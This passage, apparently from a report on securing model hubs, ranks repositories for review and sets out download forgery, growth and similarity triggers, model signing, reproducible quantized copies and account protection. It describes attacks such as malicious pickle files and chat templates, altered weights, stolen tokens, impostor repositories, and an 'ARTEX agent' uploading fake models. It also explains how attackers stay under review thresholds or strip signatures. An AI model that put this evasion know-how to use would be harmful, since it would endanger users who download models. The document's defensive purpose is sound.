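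If all four days went to A, an attacker would choose B and expect 10 malicious downloads. If the days were split equally, the attacker would choose A and expect 26.4. Spending 3.15 days on A and 0.85 on B makes the two equally attractive, at 4.3 each, and leaves C less attractive. Any other division of the four days would leave the attacker a better target. So, at least when c is the same for every repository, the plan that minimises total loss is also the best defence against an attacker who can choose a target. Displacement is a good reason to guard less popular repositories too, while still giving the most popular ones the most time.

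Random checks add some protection for repositories below the download cut-off for review. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on game theory to vary their checkpoints and dog patrols, so that attackers can't predict which entrances will be unguarded. A hub could set aside a tenth of its review time for repositories drawn at random from every part of the download ranking. The results would also help show whether popular repositories are malicious more or less often than obscure ones.

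The recorded cases show more clearly that attackers change their methods than that they move to less popular targets. ThreatRoundup reports that the ARTEX agent's first fake model hid malicious code in two pickle files and in Python files, and included an attempted attack through its template. Its second had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. A security game with a fixed list of targets doesn't capture this well, because an attacker on a model hub can create a new target in seconds, at almost no cost.

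### Forged and missing counts

Any rule that requires review above a certain number of downloads also lets attackers trigger reviews by inflating download counts. Reaching 71,206 downloads in 30 days, enough for 3,000th place in July, takes fewer than two requests a minute. One computer could push a hundred harmless repositories past that number with about three requests a second. If each took half a day to review, they would use up 50 days of reviewers' time.

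An impostor can avoid review by staying below the download threshold, or by finishing before the count reaches it. A day-old repository has at most one day's downloads, however fast they arrive. Mir2k's larger model would have escaped review under any threshold set for the top few thousand.

Downloads are also a poor measure of potential harm. Text generators drew only 17.6% of downloads in Friedman's sample, while models for comparing, representing and ranking text drew about 28.4%. Malicious code can do the same damage from either kind of repository, but the damage from altered weights depends on what the model is used for. A tampered ranking model might do harm by pushing one company's pages up in search results, but a tampered coding model could put security holes into software that thousands of other people use. A ranking for behavioural tests should therefore multiply downloads by some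 estimate of the damage per download, even a crude one.

### Four ways to rank repositories

Raw downloads are public and suit the danger of a malicious update fairly well, though repeated requests from the same machines inflate them.

The filtered count in Hugging Face's internal records, which includes at most one download per user per day, better indicates how many separate victims an attack could reach. It is also harder to forge, because the forger needs many apparent users. However, only Hugging Face can rank models by this count, and the ranking should not use Longpre and colleagues' one-year window, which would hide old models.

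A third ranking adds the downloads of copies to those of the original. Suppose a base model has 1,000 downloads a month and its quantized copies have 9,000. If someone alters the base model's weights before the repackagers convert it, the change can reach users of all 10,000 downloads. Under the logarithmic rule, the base model should therefore get 2.3c more days of testing than it would based on its own downloads alone. Code in a pickle file is normally lost during conversion, so the count for that danger should still be 1,000, plus the repackagers' machines.

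The hub already has some of the links such a ranking needs. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that lists every model related to another in a particular way, such as every quantized version of it. Unlabelled copies would be missing from the total. Each copy also needs its own review, since whoever repackages a model can add a malicious template.

The last option is to count the software that depends on a model. Ordinary open-source software has a precedent in the Criticality Score, which Google and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in 2020. OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* describes a number from 0 to 1 that expresses a project's influence and importance, based on a formula by the programmer Rob Pike:

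`score = (1 / Σ αᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))`

Each Sᵢ is a signal, αᵢ is its weight and Tᵢ is the level at which it counts in full. If the signal is mentions by other projects and Tᵢ is 9,999, a project with 99 mentions gets half the credit, since log 100 is half of log 10,000. Like the best review time, the score grows logarithmically. Phoronix's *Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score 2.0 Debuts* lists other signals, including a project's age, its number of contributors and how often they make changes.

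Critics of the Criticality Score objected that it rewards popularity and can rank unimportant projects high. One proposed alternative looks for projects that have few developers but that much other software depends on, directly or indirectly. This would suit model hubs better. Having more contributors raises a project's Criticality Score, but a model maintained by one busy volunteer is probably easier to take over than one maintained by a team. A one-person repository such as Bingsu's adetailer should rank near the top.

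OpenSSF (2022) notes that a count of dependents can include open-source software but not private company software. OpenSSF compared the score with Census II, a study of the open-source components in companies' production applications, though the Census II data lean towards older projects. The comparison suggested that a general formula for criticality would be hard to find. Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that works on the security of critical software, therefore started from both the score's list and the Census II list.

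| Ranking | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw downloads | Malicious updates that programs fetch | Repeated requests and forgery |
| Filtered downloads | Estimating separate victims | Only the hub has the records |
| Downloads including copies | Altered weights in a base model | Missing links between models |
| Dependent software | Harm inside other products | Private software is invisible |

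A hub could follow Alpha-Omega's example and review the leaders of each list. The lists will overlap, but using several gives some protection against errors in any one of them. Reviewing the loading software would cover more downloads. In Friedman's sample, repositories labelled for Transformers had 55.4% of downloads and those for Sentence Transformers had 26.8%, although the counting rules differ between libraries. A safer default in those two libraries could protect users of thousands of repositories that will never be reviewed.

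### Triggers for new repositories

All four rankings are based on past data, so a hub needs another way to choose which new repositories to review. One option is to monitor download growth. The download count displayed for the fake Privacy Filter rose by an average of at least 13,500 an hour, compared with 274 for the median repository among the 3,000 busiest. If the downloads arrived at a steady rate, a rule that sent any repository up to a week old to a reviewer after 1,000 downloads in an hour would have caught it early on its first day. The rule would work even though most of those downloads were probably fake.

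A rule based on download growth would have missed the quieter attacks. Over eight weeks, qwen2-tiny averaged about 21 downloads an hour, and Mir2k's larger model had perhaps a dozen. The rule would also flag genuine releases, such as Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files. A flag should therefore trigger a human review, and the repository should stay online in the meantime unless a scanner has also found something.

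Similarity to a known model is another useful signal. A program that compared the fake Privacy Filter's model card with OpenAI's would have shown a reviewer the one passage that differed, the instruction to run a script.

Flagging repositories by matching name alone would produce far too many false alarms, because honest repackagers also keep the original name. A matching name becomes useful when combined with other signals, such as a new account, a copied model card and a script that the original doesn't have. The check should also cover the names of models that don't exist yet. According to KIberblick, Mir2k had already created twelve empty repositories named after expected releases, including Qwen4-27B.

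A hub could also review models before they enter its trending list, since these are the models it recommends. If 20 new repositories qualified each day and each took half an hour to review, the work would take ten hours a day, which a very small team could manage.

A simpler version would make every new repository wait, say for 48 hours, before it can trend. The fake Privacy Filter, which reached first place in less than 18 hours, would have had to pass two days of scanning first. But a patient attacker can upload a clean repository and add the malicious files after the wait. To prevent this, the wait would have to restart whenever someone adds a script or changes a template. Honest newcomers would also lose some of the attention that a release gets in its first days. Exempting established developers would reduce the harm from the delay, but it would make their accounts more valuable to steal.

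Of these measures, only scanning every repository is clearly in use at Hugging Face. Its list of security features covers malware, pickle files, secrets and the outside scanners, but no rule based on growth, similarity or trending rank. The changelog for June 2026 doesn't announce one either. The company may have such rules and keep them private, since attackers could learn from a published threshold how far they can go. The software registry npm has since 2017 rejected new package names that differ from an existing name only in punctuation. A model hub can't copy that rule directly, because every account can use any model name after the slash.

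## Signing, account protection and names

Signing lets a user confirm who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. A signature check doesn't depend on judging whether the files are dangerous, so it can expose altered weights that no scanner would detect. Stronger logins and stricter naming rules help earlier, by making it harder to take over a trusted account or impersonate one.

### How model signing works

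*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing models, which works with any model format. Signing and checking take five steps.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file. The model itself doesn't change.
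4. After a download, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the publisher the user expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If one bit of one file has changed, the check fails.

Each side needs one command:

`model_signing sign my-model`

`model_signing verify my-model --signature model.sig --identity release@example.com --identity_provider PROVIDER`

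CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends one manifest for the whole folder instead of a signature for each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine new weights with an old settings file, and every signature would still be valid.

If a publisher's private key leaks, whoever finds it can sign files as that publisher. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The publisher logs in through an email account or a build system, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key for a few minutes. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which verifiers consult later. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

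A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that many deployments sign the weights but not the templates or the code around the model, so an attacker can change those without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder and verifying the signature when the model runs blocks the attack studied in the paper. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers both.

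### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a certain identity signed these exact files, but not that the model is harmless. The Open-OSS account could have signed its fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have been valid for Open-OSS. Signing is therefore much more useful against takeovers than against impersonation.

A signature protects against a takeover only if the user learns the signer's correct identity from somewhere other than the repository, because anyone who controls the repository's page can replace both the signature and the instructions for checking it. If one email account controls both the publisher's hub account and their Sigstore identity, a single successful phishing email gives the attacker both.

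An attacker can delete a model's signature more easily than forge one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, argues that software which enforces signatures must therefore refuse to start a model when the signature is missing or the check crashes. An attacker could also substitute an older version that the publisher really did sign, or a different model from the same publisher, so Kliukovkin's proposed rule checks the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

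A developer's signature is most useful if someone breaks into the hub itself. With enough access, an intruder like the one of July 2026 could replace a model's files and the hash shown beside them, but couldn't produce the developer's signature, because the signing identity is outside the hub.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature. OpenSSF and Google tried a prototype on Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, so authors don't have to change how they work. A signature that the hub adds can expose later changes to the files, but it can't show that the owner uploaded them, because a thief with the owner's token would get the same signature.

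Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of Hugging Face's most downloaded repositories are signed in 2026. The closest study is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Hugging Face with two software registries and Docker Hub, a site for ready-made software images. It found that a registry's own rules have far more effect on how many people sign than news of attacks does. That suggests signing will spread slowly on a hub whose rules don't call for it.

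Signature checking lags behind signing. Users of IBM's models have to install a separate program, make sure that no file in the folder has changed, and run the check by hand with IBM's signing address. According to Kliukovkin, enforcement during downloads was still manual in July 2026. The common loading libraries don't appear to check signatures automatically, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a signing library built so that hubs such as Hugging Face could integrate it.

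Speed is not a good reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's tests, downloading 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. The tests used one machine and a nearby server. They didn't include the time for checking the signature itself, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

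### Fifty publishers and a thousand models

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* is the most useful source on how concentrated downloads are. On October 1, 2025, fifty entities had 36.45 billion of the hub's 45.44 billion downloads, or 80.22%.

An entity in the article can include several accounts. The article combines four accounts under Google and seven under Alibaba, and it names about 70 accounts in total. It doesn't say what period its 45 billion downloads cover, but that figure is about 16 times what the 3,000 busiest repositories received in a month in July 2026, so it is almost certainly a lifetime total.

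| Who or what takes part | Number | Share of the hub's downloads |
|---|---|---|
| The top entities | 50 | 80.2% |
| Their accounts | About 70 | 80.2% |
| All of their models | 72,423 | 80.2% |
| Their most downloaded models | 1,000 | 77.9% |

Signing a thousand models would thus cover nearly as many downloads as signing all 72,423. The effort of applying login rules depends on how many people can publish. If each of the 70 accounts had 15 such people, about a thousand people would need a security key and a safer way to upload. Hugging Face is large enough to contact each of them.

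Ranking accounts by lifetime downloads favours old models. More than 74% of Google's downloads come from the BERT, T5 and ALBERT families, all several years old. LM Studio ranks only 35th, and neither it nor bartowski's account would have made the top 50 if the article hadn't merged them. Yet *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks lmstudio-community first among accounts when it counts only recent models. A hub that used lifetime downloads to choose which accounts to protect would favour publishers of older models and could miss the busiest repackager, so it should combine the lifetime list with one that counts only recent models.

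Sixteen of the fifty entities are individuals, who together account for about 10% of the hub's downloads. Only six of them published a new model in 2025. Jonatas Grosman, the most downloaded individual, had not released one for three years. The hub may struggle to reach some of these people, and they have little reason to learn a signing tool. For a popular repository that nobody updates, the hub could instead lock the files and require a new identity check before any change. This would inconvenience almost nobody and would stop a thief with an old password or token from changing the files.

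Signing and account protection also differ in who benefits. If a publisher uses a security key, everyone who downloads from that account is safer at once. A signature helps only users whose software checks it:

`protected share = share of downloads from signed models × share of those downloads that someone checks`

If the thousand models had signatures and 1% of downloads included a check, signing would protect 0.8% of the hub's downloads. Account protection should therefore come first, unless the loading libraries begin to check signatures. Transformers and Sentence Transformers could change this result by themselves, since most downloads go to repositories labelled for them. They could include a list of the thousand models and their expected signers, which would also let a program treat a missing signature as a warning.

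### Signatures for quantized copies

A developer's signature doesn't cover a GGUF copy, because conversion changes the hash. CoSAI's guide says anyone who quantizes a model should sign the result. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature proves only where the copy came from.

To link the copy to the original, the repackager also has to sign a record of how they made it. Ordinary software has a framework for such records, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records cover who built the software, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Liu and Tsai worked out what a record for a quantized model would need.

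| What to record | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights | Identifies the original |
| Number type of every tensor | A label such as Q4_K_M allows several combinations |
| Hash of the calibration file | Recomputing the file gives slightly different values |
| Version and build settings of the conversion program | They can change how weights round |
| Chat template and other settings | They aren't part of the weights |

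They then examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. None recorded everything, partly because GGUF has no field for the build settings. For 148 of the repositories, the source weights and any calibration file were publicly available, and 19 model cards listed the version of the conversion program.

Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's repositories, which disclose more than most. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards. Adding the exact number types, which are in the GGUF file's header, and the right build setting let them reproduce seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor. So exact checks of popular community copies are possible, but a checker currently has to guess some of the build details.

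The build setting affects how the program calculates a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.5. If it rounds the product from 1.56 to 1.6 before subtracting, the answer is 0.10, but if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.06. Much smaller differences of this kind can lead the conversion program to choose a different scale for a group of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

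One compiler option removes nearly all of these differences. In Liu and Tsai's test, the option changed a standard measure of text prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The calibration file is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and weights, and every value came out slightly different. Using their version instead of the published one changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Repackagers therefore have to publish the file itself, not just describe how they made it.

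A checker might hope to save effort by accepting a copy that is close to the original or by rebuilding only part of it. Neither works well against a careful attacker. Liu and Tsai altered a few stored numbers so that a model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and a statistical test that allowed for normal rounding differences missed the change. Partial rebuilding has a simple limit. If a file has N blocks, an attacker changed m of them, and the checker rebuilds k at random, then

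`chance of catching the change ≥ 1 − exp(−k × m / N)`

If an attacker changes 100 of a million blocks, a checker who rebuilds 30,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one changed block. If the attacker changed only one block, the checker would have to rebuild 950,000 for the same chance.

Users don't need to do this work themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that independent groups rebuild popular copies and publish signed results in a public log, as volunteers already rebuild packages for Debian, a version of Linux. The 198 repositories belong to 61 publishers, so persuading those publishers to keep complete records would cover the most used GGUF files. The records wouldn't help against attacks that appear only after quantization, because in those attacks the conversion is done correctly.

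Most repositories fall far short of this standard. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models had a base model listed. Some of the others are originals, but many must be copies. Even when a base model is listed, the label is only the uploader's statement.

Developers could avoid much of the problem by publishing official quantized versions and signing them with the same identity as the original. This would take continuing work, since the repackager bartowski offers 23 versions of one small Qwen model and new quantization methods keep appearing. But a developer could publish only the two or three most popular sizes and leave the rest to repackagers. Users with ordinary hardware would then have at least one version they could run without trusting a second account.

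### How PyPI and npm protected popular packages first

The software registries npm and PyPI (the main registry for Python packages) both started with their most popular projects when they began requiring two-factor login, which asks for a code or a physical key in addition to a password.

| Date | Registry | Who the rule covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages that most others depend on |
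| May 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the top 500 |
| July 2022 | PyPI | Maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads over six months (announced) |
| November 2022 | npm | Maintainers of packages with over a million weekly downloads or over 500 dependents |
| January 2024 | PyPI | Every account |

PyPI's top 1% came to about 3,500 projects. Google offered their maintainers 4,000 free security keys, though only in some countries. Maintainers could use a free phone app instead.

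Some maintainers still objected to the two-factor login rule. Markus Unterwaditzer, who maintained a small package called atomicwrites with millions of monthly downloads, considered it unpaid work for the benefit of companies. He deleted the package and uploaded it again to remove its "critical" label. This also removed the old versions, which broke other people's software until PyPI's administrators restored them. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Flask web framework, thought two-factor login was a mild demand. But he worried that nobody chooses to become critical, and that a registry that can impose one duty on volunteers with popular packages could add heavier ones later.

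Supporters replied that setting up two-factor login takes a few minutes, while a stolen account can harm millions of people. That is a good answer to the complaint about time, but it doesn't address Ronacher's concern about what might follow. PyPI later extended the rule to everyone, mainly because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages a program uses, even an obscure one. The change at least meant that PyPI no longer singled out popular maintainers.

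The type of second factor matters a great deal for a hub's most-downloaded accounts. In the npm attack of September 2025, the maintainer qix had two-factor login turned on, but the attackers collected the password and one-time code through a fake website and used both immediately. A security key or passkey would probably have stopped this, because the browser uses it only on the genuine site.

A week later, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole publishing tokens from developers' machines and used them to infect the developers' other packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. From October 2025, it limited all new publishing tokens to at most 90 days and stopped users from adding one-time codes as a second factor. A second wave infected hundreds more packages in November. On December 9, npm revoked its older tokens, many of which had no expiry date.

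Maintainers with many packages complained that they would have to replace tokens by hand several times a year. npm responded with trusted publishing, in which a build system proves its identity and gets a temporary credential, so maintainers have no token to replace. PyPI's *Introducing Trusted Publishers* (2023) had announced the same idea two years earlier. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, each package can have up to ten such connections, but trusted publishing works only with certain build services.

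Trusted publishing also moves some of the risk to the build process. PyPI's *Security model* warns that a weakness there can be as bad as a stolen password, since anyone who can change the build instructions can publish. In a project with several contributors, that may be more people than had the old token.

These precedents support protecting the most popular accounts first and then extending the rules to everyone. The first stages were small enough for the registries to find problems and help people individually. Shai-Hulud then spread through whatever packages its victims owned, so only rules for all accounts could slow it. Model repositories are less exposed to this kind of spread because they usually contain weights rather than code that installs itself, but an attacker with a stolen hub token can still change every repository the token can write to.

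### What Hugging Face offers

In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced its own version of trusted publishing. Its *Trusted Publishers* explains that a build system gets a token that lasts one hour and can change only one repository, whereas a personal token works until someone revokes it. The owner chooses which source-code repository may publish, and can also limit publishing to one branch and one set of build instructions. Hugging Face recommends these restrictions. Without them, any automated job in that source-code repository could upload a new model.

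Short-lived tokens would make old leaks like the ones Lasso Security found harmless. They help less against a thief who is already inside the build system, because uploading a malicious file takes seconds and the file stays up after the token expires. Owners also have to revoke their old tokens, because setting up a trusted publisher doesn't disable them.

| Measure | Who can use it | Main limit |
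|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Everyone | Optional, unless a paying organisation requires it |
| Trusted publishing | Owners of any repository | Old tokens keep working |
| Service accounts for automated uploads | Enterprise customers | Don't help individuals |
| Signed Git commits | Everyone | Programs that fetch models don't check them |
| Verified badge | Organisations with a confirmed email domain | Confirms the organisation, not the files |

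According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, only organisations on a paid plan can require all their members to use two-factor login. This is an odd feature to charge for, because ten of the fifty most-downloaded entities are universities or their research groups, and one careless member could expose a model that millions of machines download. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have any login rule based on downloads, but it could require security keys for the 70 or so most-downloaded accounts and let them enforce two-factor login for free.

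### Retired names and official marks

Login rules don't help when a stranger claims an account name its owner has abandoned, as Saraf and Balassiano did in their tests. GitHub has had a partial remedy since 2018. If people downloaded a repository's full history more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account, GitHub permanently retires that combination of account and repository name. Someone else can take the account name but can't recreate the popular repository under it. Researchers at Checkmarx later found ways around this block, and GitHub closed them.

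A model hub could go further and retire every repository name that ever held a public model, so that old scripts would get an error instead of a stranger's files. A list of a few million names takes very little storage, so the hub wouldn't need a popularity threshold. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a policy on retired names.

Reserving names works less well against impersonation. A hub can stop strangers from registering a well-known company's exact name, but Open-OSS wasn't any company's name. An organisation also has a display name separate from the account name in its web address, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to change your username*. Programs use only the account name, so that is the one to check.

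People can also look for the verified badge, which Hugging Face awards after checking an organisation's email domain. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF asked why a new organisation was still waiting and was told that the company reviews such requests regularly. The badge would help someone tell OpenAI's account from Open-OSS if they knew that OpenAI had one. Its absence means little, because individuals such as Bingsu can't get an organisation's badge. The badge also doesn't help when a program loads a model by name, because the program doesn't check for it.

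No badge shows that a copy is faithful to its original. CoSAI's guide allows anyone to add a signed statement about a model, so a developer could sign a list of hashes for the copies it has checked. The hub could then display "checked by Qwen" beside a file in Unsloth's account, and remove the mark automatically if Unsloth changed the file. A user could rely on that mark without knowing either account's reputation, and a loading program could check it too.
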